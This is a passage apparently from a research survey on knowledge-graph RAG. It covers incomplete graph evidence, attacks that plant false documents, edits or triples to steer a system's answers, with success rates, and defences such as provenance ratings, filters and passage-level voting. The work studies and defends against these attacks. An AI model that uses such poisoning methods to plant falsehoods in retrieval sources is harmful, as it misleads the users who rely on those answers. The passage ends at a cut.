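| Method | Intact | Severed | Similar distractors |
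|---|---|---|---|
| Subgraph only | 62.76% | 55.41% | 62.14% |
| With relevance notes | 69.02% | 47.39% | 66.63% |
| With notes and sufficiency check | 69.02% | 67.85% | 60.10% |

The check raised accuracy on severed graphs to 67.85%. Average accuracy over all five states was 62.78%, up from 57.17% with only the subgraph. The check also stopped the system from answering some questions it could have answered. With similar distractors, accuracy fell below what the model achieved without notes.

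The improvement on severed graphs may not carry over to real ones. Pham and colleagues report that the words "Unknown entity" appear in the prompt for about 99% of the severed subgraphs, so the network could have learned to associate this phrase with missing evidence. It can't have relied on the phrase alone, or it would have caught nearly all the severed graphs. But real graphs don't usually mark where a fact is missing, so the check needs another test with the phrase removed.

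A system can score well on abstention by declining to answer too often. Another system in the study, which looks for connected groups of facts, scored 69.86% on severed graphs, slightly more than the sufficiency check. But it scored only 31.33% on intact ones, because it often declined to answer when the evidence was complete.

Pham and colleagues also tried to decide from the question alone whether the system needed the graph. The best version skipped about 12% of searches and raised average accuracy from 55.41% to 56.81%. A more aggressive version skipped 68% of searches and lowered accuracy to 53.09%. Because the decision depends only on the question, it must be the same for all five versions of a question, whether the subgraph is intact, severed or wrong.

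### Why a missing triple does not make a fact false

If a graph contains no edge from Croatia to the euro, a system could conclude that Croatia doesn't use the euro. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (Li and Song, 2026) explains why that conclusion isn't valid in general. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

If a knowledge graph has no edge for the claim that Croatia uses the euro, the claim may be false, or it may be true and nobody has added the edge. The graph is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the graph must make the same decision in both. Rejecting the claim is wrong if Croatia uses the euro, and accepting it is wrong if Croatia doesn't. A more thorough search of the same graph can't help, because the graph doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

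The argument applies only to rules that use the graph alone. A recent news article, or the model's own knowledge, might show which world is real. The argument also doesn't apply if we know the graph is complete for the relation in question. If a company keeps a full list of its employees, anyone missing from the list doesn't work there. Most relations in Wikidata come with no such guarantee.

Li and Song suggest that a system should put each claim into one of four groups:

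- **Supported:** the graph contains reliable facts that lead to the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the graph contains reliable facts that are incompatible with it.
- **Unsupported:** the graph contains neither.
- **Out of schema:** the graph has no way to express the claim, such as how French shopkeepers felt about the euro.

An unsupported claim may be true, so the system should keep it as a possibility, search again, or abstain. It can be hard to tell an unsupported claim from a contradicted one. Panama uses both the balboa and the US dollar, so a triple that lists only the balboa doesn't contradict a passage about Panama's use of the dollar. Software that assumes one currency per country would wrongly treat the two as contradictory.

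A hard restriction, like the one in Graph-constrained Reasoning, treats unsupported and contradicted paths in the same way, since it gives both a probability of zero. Li and Song describe a softer alternative, which lowers the probability of a candidate according to how poorly it fits the graph:

new weight = model's probability × e^(−λE)

E is the penalty for a poor fit, and λ sets how much influence the graph has. The system then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the euro a probability of 60% and the kuna 40%, and an old graph contains only the kuna. If λ = 1, the kuna has no penalty and the euro has a penalty of 1 for lacking support in the graph, the euro's probability falls to about 36%. If the system treats the kuna triple as contradicting the euro and raises the euro's penalty to 3, its probability falls to about 7%. With a hard restriction to answers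 in the graph, it falls to zero.

In this example the system always wrongly prefers the kuna. But the softer method keeps the euro available, so a dated passage about Croatia's switch could still change the result. Li and Song caution that a good fit with the graph doesn't prove an answer true, because false triples count as support too. Their method also requires someone to set the penalties, and sensible values depend on how complete the graph is, which is often unknown.

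### Filling the gaps

The best way to deal with a missing triple depends on why it is missing. In graphs that a language model has built from documents, many missing facts are in the source text, but the model didn't extract them (*OMNIA (2026)*). A system that still has the documents can search them for the missing fact. If nobody has recorded the fact, the system has to find a new source or infer it.

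*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) infers missing facts from patterns in the rest of the graph. The system finds which relations usually connect entities of a given type, then uses numerical representations of the graph to suggest likely entities, and a language model chooses among them. If France had no currency edge, for example, the system could suggest the euro because countries normally have a currency edge and many similar countries use the euro. The improvements held with several language models, so a stronger model alone doesn't seem to make up for missing links. However, the same kind of pattern could wrongly suggest the euro for Switzerland, and a prediction added to the prompt as an ordinary triple looks the same as a checked fact.

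*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) checks whether each restored triple matches one that the researchers deleted and whether a retrieved passage supports it. The two results can differ because a model may restore the right fact from memory, without a document to support it. The tests delete triples that the answers need, with a probability of 20% or 40%, so they are closer to GRACE's severed graphs than to the random damage in OKGQA.

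Overall accuracy on such damaged graphs is hard to interpret by itself. *MissDiag* (2026) points out that a lower score can come from the missing evidence, from how the system reacts to the gap, or from how the test is scored. A system that abstains after losing a necessary fact can lose as many points as one that makes up an answer.

Using the language model to fill in missing facts creates a further problem when the graph is meant to check the model's answers. If the model adds the false claim that Croatia uses the kuna, the graph will later match the model's answer, but the match adds no evidence because both came from the model.

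## False material planted in documents and graphs

An attacker can try to make a system claim that France uses the franc without changing the language model, by putting a false document where the system will find it or a false triple in its graph. Researchers call this *poisoning*. Unlike the accidental contradictions described earlier, the false material can be written to target one particular question.

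Researchers define attackers by what those attackers can change, what they know and what they want. The weakest attackers can only add documents to a source the system collects, such as the open web. Stronger ones can edit documents the system already trusts, or change the triples in its graph. Attackers usually know which questions they are targeting, and some can read the graph or see the system's replies. Many want the system to give one specific wrong answer. Others accept any wrong answer, or want the system to refuse a question it could have answered.

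For a planted document to work, the retriever must select it for the targeted question and the model must change its answer because of it. Even a convincing document fails if better matches keep it out of the prompt, and ranking first doesn't help if the model treats the document as false.

### Five planted passages, then one

Most later research builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues published in 2024. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) summarizes its main result as a success rate above 90% with five planted passages per question. The Natural Questions collection used in the test has about 2.68 million passages, so the five made up roughly one in 500,000. A large collection offers little protection because the retriever passes on only the few passages that best match the question.

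PoisonedRAG's planted passages contain the targeted question word for word, which makes them easy to retrieve but also easy to detect. For each of 100 questions, Kumar and Sahaym had a retriever rank the five planted passages and five genuine ones. On average, 4.79 of the top five were planted. The average fell to 2.40 when they deleted only the question from the planted passages. Making a planted document harder to detect may therefore also make it harder to retrieve.

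Later attacks need only one planted document per question. Two of them, CorruptRAG and AuthChain, try to produce a wrong answer, while a "jamming" attack tries to stop the system from answering. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on three sets of questions. Against ordinary RAG, CorruptRAG produced the chosen answer 79.9% of the time on average, and PoisonedRAG 79.8%. If each attack planted its usual number of documents, PoisonedRAG's four extra documents did not raise its success rate above CorruptRAG's. GPT-5.4's results in the *DRNOISE* experiments suggest that newer models don't solve the problem.

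Several of these attacks present the falsehood as a correction or a recent development. An attacker can write any date, so a model that prefers the newest source will choose the planted one.

### Whether an extracted graph resists

If a system builds its graph from documents, a planted text also has to get through the extraction step. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this protects the system. They wrote four sets of about 300 questions that each take several facts to answer, and compared ordinary RAG with Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded less often against both graph systems. The researchers then designed an attack that exploits the graph.

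The attack targets relations that several questions share. For example, "How can we detect the malware Stuxnet?" and "How can we stop it?" both depend on which technique Stuxnet uses. If the graph links Stuxnet to a false technique, both answers can be wrong. The table shows the attack success rates and, in the last column, the average number of questions each planted relation affected.

| Questions | PoisonedRAG, ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG, Microsoft GraphRAG | Shared-relation attack, Microsoft GraphRAG | Questions per relation |
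|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% | 3.4 |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 3.2 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 |

The attacker in this test could add text but could not see the documents or the graph, so had to guess the shared relations from the questions. Replies to other questions did not change, so ordinary users would have had no reason to suspect anything. The shared-relation attack also needed less planted text per question than PoisonedRAG, by 16% to 32% when GPT-4o wrote the text.

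Liang and colleagues give two reasons why PoisonedRAG weakens. The extracting model may leave out part of the planted text, especially when it reads true text on the same subject alongside it. The search also favors entities with many connections, and a newly invented claim has few. These effects help only if the collection contains enough true text to compete with the false. Amamou and colleagues built their graph from retrieved documents with false answers, and GraphRAG did worse than plain text.

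The size of the effect is less certain, because these success rates count any wrong answer, including mistakes the system would have made anyway. If GraphRAG is better at questions that need several facts, its rate will be lower even if it does not resist the attack. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only replies that support the attacker's chosen answer. They too found that graph systems weaken PoisonedRAG, which makes the resistance more credible. The table averages their results over MuSiQue and two question sets made for testing GraphRAG, one on stories and one on medicine.

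| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | Shared-relation attack | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

Local search collects facts about the entities closest to the question, while global search picks whole communities by their summaries. A few planted texts rarely dominate the summary of a large community, which probably explains why global search resisted them best. HippoRAG 2, another graph system, has only one kind of search.

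KEPo, the attack that Chen and colleagues designed, connects a false claim to true facts already in the graph and presents the claim as the latest stage of a development. The attacker can add text and question the system, but can't see its documents or graph. Changing the model that writes the final answer made little difference. On the story questions with LightRAG's local search, KEPo succeeded 62.9% to 64.0% of the time with models from four different families.

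Success rates depend heavily on the test. On the medical questions in this comparison, the shared-relation attack succeeded against local search 28.7% of the time. Liang and colleagues report 73.8% on their own medical questions, even when they count only the chosen answer. Each team also reports the best results for its own attack. The two studies are therefore good evidence that a graph weakens attacks designed for plain documents, but not a reliable basis for ranking the attacks designed for graphs.

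### Small edits to trusted documents

An attacker may also be able to change a document the system already uses, such as a Wikipedia article. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two such attacks on Microsoft GraphRAG, with 20 to 30 questions per document.

The first attack rewrites a few passages to change the answer to a chosen question. It succeeded on 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% of those about the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and 91.2% of those about Japan's asset price bubble. PoisonedRAG averaged a 70.4% success rate on the same documents.

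The attack changed an average of 155 of the 94,496 words in *The Little Prince* and more than 300 words in each of the other two texts. These changes are small, at most about 0.8% of a document. The paper's summary reports a change of only 48 words in *The Little Prince*, which was the smallest edit.

The second attack, which targets no particular question, makes references to people and things slightly vaguer so that the extracting model no longer recognizes that two mentions refer to the same entity. In a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian war, Wen and colleagues changed 60 of 134,072 words, or 0.045%. GraphRAG's accuracy fell from 95% to 50%, and LightRAG's from 90% to 45%. A simpler attack that replaced words with synonyms only lowered both to 85%, so the choice of words seems to matter. The test had so few questions, though, that GraphRAG's fall to 50% amounts to about 9 to 14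 more wrong answers.

After the edits, only 28% of the edges in GraphRAG's original graph remained. The edits may not have caused all of that loss, because a language model can extract somewhat different graphs from the same text in separate runs.

This weakness is specific to extracted graphs. A person reading the edited article would probably still understand whom each sentence is about, and a model given the passage as text might too. But when a graph splits one person into two entities, it can lose the path between two facts about that person, and the gap remains for every later question.

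### Changing an existing graph

The attacks described so far change documents and rely on the system to turn them into triples. An attacker who can write to the graph itself can skip that step. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added false triples to the subgraphs of 1,628 questions from WebQSP, a question set based on Freebase. They added at most 20 per question, while the average subgraph had 4,228 triples. The false triples used only entities and relations already in the graph, and all the correct triples stayed in place.

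The table shows results for four graph methods. In the last column, a reply gets full marks only if it lists every right answer and no wrong ones. About half of the questions have more than one right answer.

| Method | At least one right answer | F1 | Exactly the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | 85.87% → 75.61% | 70.34% → 38.06% | 45.76% → 8.85% |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 89.80% → 85.75% | 71.07% → 63.94% | 44.29% → 34.52% |
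| G-Retriever | 72.36% → 67.38% | 52.39% → 46.31% | 31.88% → 25.86% |
| SubgraphRAG | 80.28% → 75.98% | 66.94% → 50.22% | 51.29% → 27.52% |

Reasoning on Graphs lost most of its exactly correct replies, but three quarters of its replies still contained a right answer, because the false triples mainly added wrong answers next to the right ones. One question asked which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. The system answered Spanish before the attack and Italian, German, French and Spanish afterwards. A user can tell from that list that something is wrong, but couldn't tell from a single false answer.

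Adding the same number of random false triples lowered the F1 score of Reasoning on Graphs only to 67.38%, so targeting matters much more than the amount of false material. The false triples usually met the first condition for a successful attack, since the software retrieved at least one for more than 90% of questions. They met the second condition less often. On a harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG used the attacker's answers in only about half the cases where it had retrieved them.

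Zhao and colleagues suggest that Graph-constrained Reasoning resisted the attack better because a general-purpose model makes its final choice, but their own results make this doubtful. When GPT-3.5 handled the final step in both methods, the F1 score still fell by 36% for Reasoning on Graphs, compared with 10% for Graph-constrained Reasoning. The difference must arise earlier, in the paths each method retrieves. The researchers also built the attack with the model that plans the paths for Reasoning on Graphs, so it may have worked best against that method.

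An attacker can also remove true facts. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) attacked a system that translates questions into database queries and runs them on DBpedia or Wikidata. The attack deletes a limited number of triples around the correct answer. For a question about the daughter of the person who discovered radium, the relevant triples connect radium to Marie Curie, and Marie Curie to Irène Joliot-Curie. The paper reports that the attack was effective and mostly did not affect other questions.

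They count any change in the answer as a successful attack, but a plausible wrong name is more harmful than no result. If the deletion leaves the query with no result, the system can report that it found nothing, while a wrong name gives neither the system nor the user any sign of an error.

### What each attacker needs

These attacks require very different kinds of access, so their success rates don't measure the same risk.

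| Attack | What the attacker must change | What else the attacker needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Adds documents | The targeted questions | The chosen wrong answer |
| Liang and colleagues | Adds documents | The targeted questions | Any wrong answer, or the chosen one |
| Chen and colleagues | Adds documents | The targeted questions and the system's replies | The chosen wrong answer |
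| Wen and colleagues, targeted | Edits existing documents | The targeted questions and the general design of the system | The intended wrong answer |
| Wen and colleagues, general | Edits existing documents | No particular questions | Lower accuracy overall |
| Zhao and colleagues | Adds triples | The targeted questions and a view of the graph | Lower scores, attacker's answers in the reply |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Deletes triples | The targeted question, a view of the graph and use of the system | Any changed answer |

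Almost anyone can publish a web page, so attacks that only add documents are the most practical against a system that searches the web. Many people can also edit Wikipedia, but other editors can undo the change before the system copies the page. Deleting triples from a graph is harder. Zhao and colleagues note that many graphs, including Wikidata, require extra permissions for some changes.

Neither study of existing graphs tested this obstacle. Zhao and colleagues changed prepared subgraphs, and Pokharel and colleagues assumed the attacker could send deletion commands to the database. The results show what happens after a successful edit, but not how likely an edit is to succeed or last. Pokharel and colleagues mention misinformation campaigns against Wikidata, but the page they cite lists political edits to Wikipedia.

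### Controlling who can write, and recording who did

The first defence is to control who can add or change material. If only a company's staff can write to its collection, an outsider needs a stolen account or a helper inside to plant false material. Such controls can't protect a search of the open web, but they suit a curated graph well. The shared-relation attack suggests that reviewers should first check the relations many questions depend on, since a false one there does more damage than one that few questions use.

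Restricting who can write to the company's own collection doesn't help if the company automatically copies in pages that outsiders can edit. The company could keep a checked copy of each page and review every change, but then its answers would lag behind events.

A system can also record where each fact came from and give more weight to trusted sources. Liang and colleagues tried a simple version on MuSiQue, adding a trust rating to every text before GraphRAG built its graph. Genuine texts got 5 out of 5 and questionable sources got 3. The success rate of their attack fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, by far the largest effect of any defence they tested.

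That figure is probably optimistic, because the experimenters knew which texts they had planted. Kumar and Sahaym noticed the same problem in their own experiments, where the source name alone perfectly separated planted documents from genuine ones, and they refused to count this as detection. A real system has to rate its sources without knowing which texts are planted, and a planted edit to a trusted page would receive the page's high rating. Even with ideal ratings, the attack succeeded almost half the time. The system only showed the model the ratings and did not stop it from using low-rated text.

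### Filtering out suspicious documents

A third defence is to detect planted text before the model reads it. The simplest methods have done badly against attacks on graphs. One of them measures *perplexity*, or how poorly a language model predicts a text. Liang and colleagues found that perplexity hardly distinguished planted text written by GPT-4o from genuine text. When a smaller Llama model had written the planted texts, catching 80% of them meant also flagging 60% of the genuine ones. The detectors Wen and colleagues tried found at most 12% of the edited passages.

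Rewording the user's question before the search didn't help much either, lowering the success rate of the shared-relation attack by at most 2.9 points. Chen and colleagues tested three defences against KEPo, and none lowered its success rate by more than 0.6 points. But two of the three were designed for documents with hidden instructions to the model, so they were poorly suited to KEPo, which plants false facts.

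Researchers have reported nearly perfect detection of PoisonedRAG with other filters, and Kumar and Sahaym examined whether these results can be trusted. A filter usually gives each document a score for how suspicious it looks. Researchers often report the *AUROC*, the probability that a random planted document scores higher than a random genuine one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. But a working filter also needs a fixed threshold above which it blocks a document, and that threshold can be in the wrong place even when the ranking is good.

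For example, suppose genuine documents score between 0 and 0.2, planted ones score between 0.3 and 0.4, and the filter blocks everything above 0.5. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but the filter blocks nothing.

Kumar and Sahaym searched the test material of 21 published evaluations for clues that had nothing to do with whether a document was true. In 8 of the evaluations, the planted passages verifiably contained the user's question word for word. In another 5, unusual length or repetition could give the passages away. Kumar and Sahaym then removed such clues and kept the false claims. The table shows how this affected two filters and their own detector.

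| Filter | Clue removed | AUROC | Planted documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | Copied question | 0.953 → 0.758 | 19.1% → 76.3% |
| Their own detector | Unusual length | 1.000 → 0.953 | 0% → 98.6% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Unusual length | Gives no score | 0% → 82.7% |

RAGuard's ranking and decisions both got worse. About 93% of the changed passages were still retrieved, so most of the attack remained usable. The researchers' own detector still ranked the documents well after the length changed, with an AUROC of 0.953, but at its fixed threshold it let almost every planted document through. The AUROC alone does not reveal this failure. With a threshold that also blocked 5% of the genuine documents, the detector would have missed 32.1% of the planted ones.

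A filter that blocks 5% of genuine documents can also block far more genuine documents than planted ones when planted ones are rare. Suppose a system retrieves 10,000 documents in a day and 20 of them are planted. If the filter catches 80% of the planted documents, it will block 16 of those and 499 genuine ones, so about 97% of the documents it blocks are genuine. Of the 21 evaluations, 12 did not report how many genuine documents the filter blocked at its working threshold.

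TrustRAG held up better when Kumar and Sahaym ran its published code on sets of five planted and five genuine passages. It removed 99.6% of the planted passages when they contained the question and 98.0% when they didn't, along with about 12% of the genuine ones. TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages, and five planted copies form such a group with or without the question. It would probably remove much less in an attack that plants only one document.

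When TrustRAG received only the retriever's five highest-ranked passages, its removal rate was again high, at 99.0%. But it returned no passages for 84 of the 100 questions, because nearly all of the top five were planted. Removing the planted passages stops the false answer, but the model must then answer from memory alone.

The study used only 40 test questions per condition and collections of 21,000 to about 34,000 documents, far smaller than a real search index, and the researchers rewrote most of the filters themselves. Their two clues predicted which collections would make detection look easy, but often failed to predict how well a particular filter would work. They don't recommend their own detector, because an attacker who adapted to it got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

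### Answering from each passage separately

The last defence, RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), is designed for cases where some planted passages reach the model. It has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer based on it, but it can't affect how the model reads the other passages.

A simple vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose that the system retrieves ten genuine passages about France's currency. Seven lead to "euro", one old passage leads to "franc", and two give no answer. An attacker then gets *m* planted passages into the ten, and in the worst case each one replaces a passage that supported the euro. The euro still wins if

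7 − m > 1 + m

This holds for one or two planted passages, regardless of their content. With three, the vote is tied at four each, and with four, the franc gets the most votes.

RobustRAG combines keywords or next-word probabilities rather than counting whole answers, but its guarantee has the same form. For a given question and a maximum number of planted passages among those retrieved, it can calculate a minimum answer quality that holds whatever the attacker writes. Filters that depend on recognizing suspicious text cannot provide this guarantee.

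The guarantee fails when more planted passages are retrieved than the limit allows. In the ranking test by Kumar and Sahaym, for example, PoisonedRAG's passages took all five top places for 86 of 100 questions, so combining the answers from those five passages could not produce the true one. The method is better suited to attacks that plant a single document, if several genuine passages support the right answer.

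Answering from each passage separately also makes it harder to combine facts. If one passage says that Paris is the capital of France and another says that France uses the euro, neither alone shows which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris. Graph systems are built largely for such questions, but they merge documents before the model answers. One false edge can then appear in both an entity's description and a community summary. Counting retrieved items would no longer limit the attacker's influence, so the system would have to separate the sources before building the graph to provide this kind of guarantee.

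## Methods for deciding which source to believe

RobustRAG can outvote a false passage only if the system also retrieves enough true ones, so voting cannot settle a conflict between a single passage and the model's memory. A prompt can tell the model in advance which source to trust, but this hurts accuracy when the other source is right. Researchers have therefore tried to settle each conflict separately, using the model's word probabilities, facts extracted from the passage, and estimates of how reliable each source is.

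### Amplifying the context

*Context-aware decoding*, or CAD, runs the model twice for every word it writes, once with the passage and once without. It then boosts the words that the passage made more likely:

new score = score with context + α × (score with context − score without context)

The scores are logarithms of probabilities, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 0, the model answers as usual. Researchers often use α = 1 for question answering.

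Suppose that without a passage, a model gives the euro a probability of 80% as France's currency and the franc 20%. With the false passage in the prompt, it gives the euro 30% and the franc 70%. CAD with α = 1 multiplies each probability by its own relative change:

euro: 0.30 × (0.30 / 0.80) = 0.11

franc: 0.70 × (0.70 / 0.20) = 2.45

After rescaling, the franc has a probability of 96%.

A fixed α amplifies the context just as strongly when there is hardly any conflict. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) sets α separately for each word, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of probabilities, which measures how much they differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. In the example, the divergence is 0.19, and the franc's probability rises from 70% to 78% instead of 96%.

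In another example, the model is asked for Croatia's currency. From memory, it gives the kuna a probability of 80% and the euro 20%. A passage that correctly names the euro changes these to 30% and 70%. The numbers are the same as before, so CAD again gives the passage's answer 96% and AdaCAD gives it 78%, but this time the passage is right. The divergence is 0.19 in both examples because it measures how much the two sources differ, and it would be the same if they were swapped.

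Pham and Tran looked for this pattern in real questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B subgraphs with a false answer and recorded AdaCAD's α at the first word of the reply. AdaCAD's published code uses a different logarithm, so α can't exceed 0.69. It averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within chance. On average, α was 0.069 higher with a false subgraph than with the correct one for the same question, so a higher α is a weak sign that the subgraph is false.

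For 267 questions, Llama knew the right answer and the subgraph gave a false one.

| Reply | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.0% | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| Abstained | 68.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |
| Wrong | 19.9% | 47.9% | 69.7% |

Pham and Tran conclude that amplification turns abstentions into wrong answers. That's plausible, but only the ordinary reader was explicitly instructed to reply "INSUFFICIENT" when neither source supported an answer. The strength of the amplification also can't be the whole explanation, because CAD used a larger α than AdaCAD and still gave fewer wrong answers.

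The published results for AdaCAD look better, partly because of what they reward. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B.

| Question set | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
| TriviaQA | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| Average of all six sets | 60.4% | 49.1% | 62.5% |
| Average without NQ-Swap | 62.9% | 43.3% | 62.6% |

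NQ-Swap consists of passages in which entities have been substituted, and a reply counts as correct if it gives the substituted answer. Excluding NQ-Swap, AdaCAD's advantage over ordinary decoding disappears for this model and shrinks to less than one point for Llama 2 13B.

Context-aware decoding (CAD) does badly even with good passages. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) reports that CAD lowered Llama 2 70B's score on TriviaQA from 76.1% to 31.4%, although the passages came with the questions as suitable evidence. The paper's own method starts from the model's next-token scores without a passage, then adds the difference between its scores with a relevant passage and with an irrelevant one. This method reached 81.7% on TriviaQA, but it too relies on the relevant passage being true.

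Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show why no fixed strength can work for both France and Croatia. For any two answers, CAD and its relatives compute

new log-odds = (1 − τ) × log-odds from memory + τ × log-odds with context

where τ = 0 means memory alone, τ = 1 is ordinary reading, and CAD uses τ = 1 + α. In the French example, the log-odds for the euro are 1.39 from memory and −0.85 with the passage, so the two answers tie at τ = 0.62. A lower τ gives the euro and a higher one the franc. The Croatian answers tie at the same point, so any setting that gets France right gets Croatia wrong.

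The method chooses τ for each word. If the model's top word has a higher probability with the context than without it, the method gives more weight to the context. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the model's memory. On questions where the model was right and the context wrong, exact match rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33% across four model families, and it did not fall when the context was right. The test used only facts that a model got right in all three wordings or wrong in all three.

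This is a real improvement, but the model still gave a wrong answer or no answer at least two thirds of the time. In the French example, the top probability falls from 80% to 70%, so the method correctly favors the model's memory. It would also favor memory for Croatia, where memory is out of date. Comparing confidence helps only to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right.

### TruthfulRAG: looking for conflicting facts

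CAD and AdaCAD compare probabilities one word at a time. Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, look for conflicts between whole facts instead. The model first extracts triples from the retrieved text, and software joins them into a graph. The software then finds the entities and relations that best match the question and follows paths of up to two steps from those entities. It scores each path by how much of the question it covers:

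path score = α × share of the key entities on the path + β × share of the key relations on the path

Here α and β are fixed weights, unrelated to CAD's α. The ten best paths go on to the last stage, which measures the model's uncertainty by its *entropy*. Entropy is 0 bits when the model is certain of the next word and 2 bits when it is evenly split between four words. For each path, the software calculates

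change in entropy = entropy with the path − entropy with no context

If the change exceeds a threshold (1 for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral 7B, 3 for Qwen2.5 7B), the software labels the path "corrective" and keeps it. The model then answers from the corrective paths.

Suppose the model is nearly certain that France uses the euro, and the retrieved text produces one triple with the euro and one with the franc. The euro triple leaves the entropy near 0, so the software drops it. The franc triple might leave the model undecided between several answers and raise the entropy to 2 bits, so the software keeps it. The final prompt would then contain only the false triple. If the model's knowledge of Croatia's currency were out of date, the same rule would keep the true triple from an up-to-date text.

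The entropy test can also miss a conflict. If the franc triple makes the model switch confidently to the franc, the entropy is low both before and after, so the change is close to zero.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four question sets, most of them built around conflicts. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No documents | Passages as text | FaithfulRAG | TruthfulRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
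| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 68.6% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.9% | 68.8% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2% | 62.2% | 80.7% | 81.3% |

FaithfulRAG, an earlier method, compares the model's own facts with the text before answering. TruthfulRAG scored 0.2 to 2.3 points higher. With GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulRAG's graph without the entropy filter averaged about 77.4%, so the filter added only 1.4 points. When the passages contained no conflict, TruthfulRAG was slightly more accurate than plain text, scoring 93.2% against 89.9% on MuSiQue.

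These scores mostly measure how well a model follows the text. FaithEval's counterfactual task counts the passage's false answer as correct, which would explain why GPT-4o-mini scored only 4.6% on FaithEval without documents. Liu and colleagues also say they want models to follow retrieved knowledge consistently.

Pham and Tran tested TruthfulRAG on correct subgraphs and on subgraphs whose answer edge was false, scoring it by correct minus wrong answers. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it scored close to an ordinary prompt on both the correct subgraphs (68.0 against 70.5) and the false ones (−70.7 against −63.9). With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored two points higher than the ordinary prompt on correct subgraphs (58.1 against 55.7) but 39 points lower on false ones (−58.1 against −19.1). Pham and Tran have a competing method, and they gave TruthfulRAG triples instead of the passages it is designed for. But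 they used the published code, and Llama also did worse with TruthfulRAG than with the ordinary prompt on ClashEval's altered passages (−72.6 against −55.0).

### When to answer, and from which source

Pham and Tran's own method starts from the correct-minus-wrong score. An abstention is worth 0, while an answer with a probability *q* of being right is worth on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

This is positive only if *q* is above one half. The system should therefore give its most probable answer if that answer is more likely right than wrong, and otherwise abstain. If the euro has a probability of 45%, the franc 40% and everything else 15%, it should abstain because no answer is above 50%. The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a correct one does. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold rises to 80%.

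To get these probabilities in a conflict, the system has to compare the two sources. Bayes' rule gives

log(odds that the context is right, not memory) = log(prior odds) + log(evidence ratio)

The prior odds describe how often the context is right when it conflicts with memory in a given system. The evidence ratio compares how likely the evidence would be if the context were right with how likely it would be if memory were right.

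Suppose the context is right three times as often as memory, so the prior odds for the context are 3 to 1. The model answers "the euro" in six tries out of six, a result that is six times as common when memory is right as when the context is right. The odds for the context become 3 × 1/6 = 1/2. If one of the two sources must be right, memory now has a two-thirds probability of being right, and the system should answer "the euro". AdaCAD's divergence is about equally large whichever source is right, so its evidence ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 3 to 1.

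A method that ignores the prior does the same thing with each question, however common false contexts are. If *f* is the share of contexts that are right, its average score is

score = f × (score on right contexts) + (1 − f) × (score on wrong contexts)

Changing *f* only changes how many questions of each kind go into the average, so each method's score plotted against *f* is a straight line. Someone who knows *f* can choose the best method for that value and so score on the upper edge of these lines. That edge bends upward wherever the best method changes, so no single method can match it unless it is best at every *f*.

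Take a method that follows the context and scores 70 on right contexts and −65 on wrong ones, and a memory-first method that scores 40 and −8. They are equally good when

−65 + 135f = −8 + 48f

which gives f ≈ 0.66.

| Share of right contexts | Follows the context | Memory first | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −51.5 | −3.2 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 56.5 | 35.2 | 0 |

Each of the three is best in one row. The figures are close to what Pham and Tran measured with Qwen for an ordinary prompt and for Astute RAG.

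The proof assumes that systems differ only in their share of right contexts. If false contexts are more convincing in one system than in another, the scores at both ends of the line can differ too.

### Four versions of each graph

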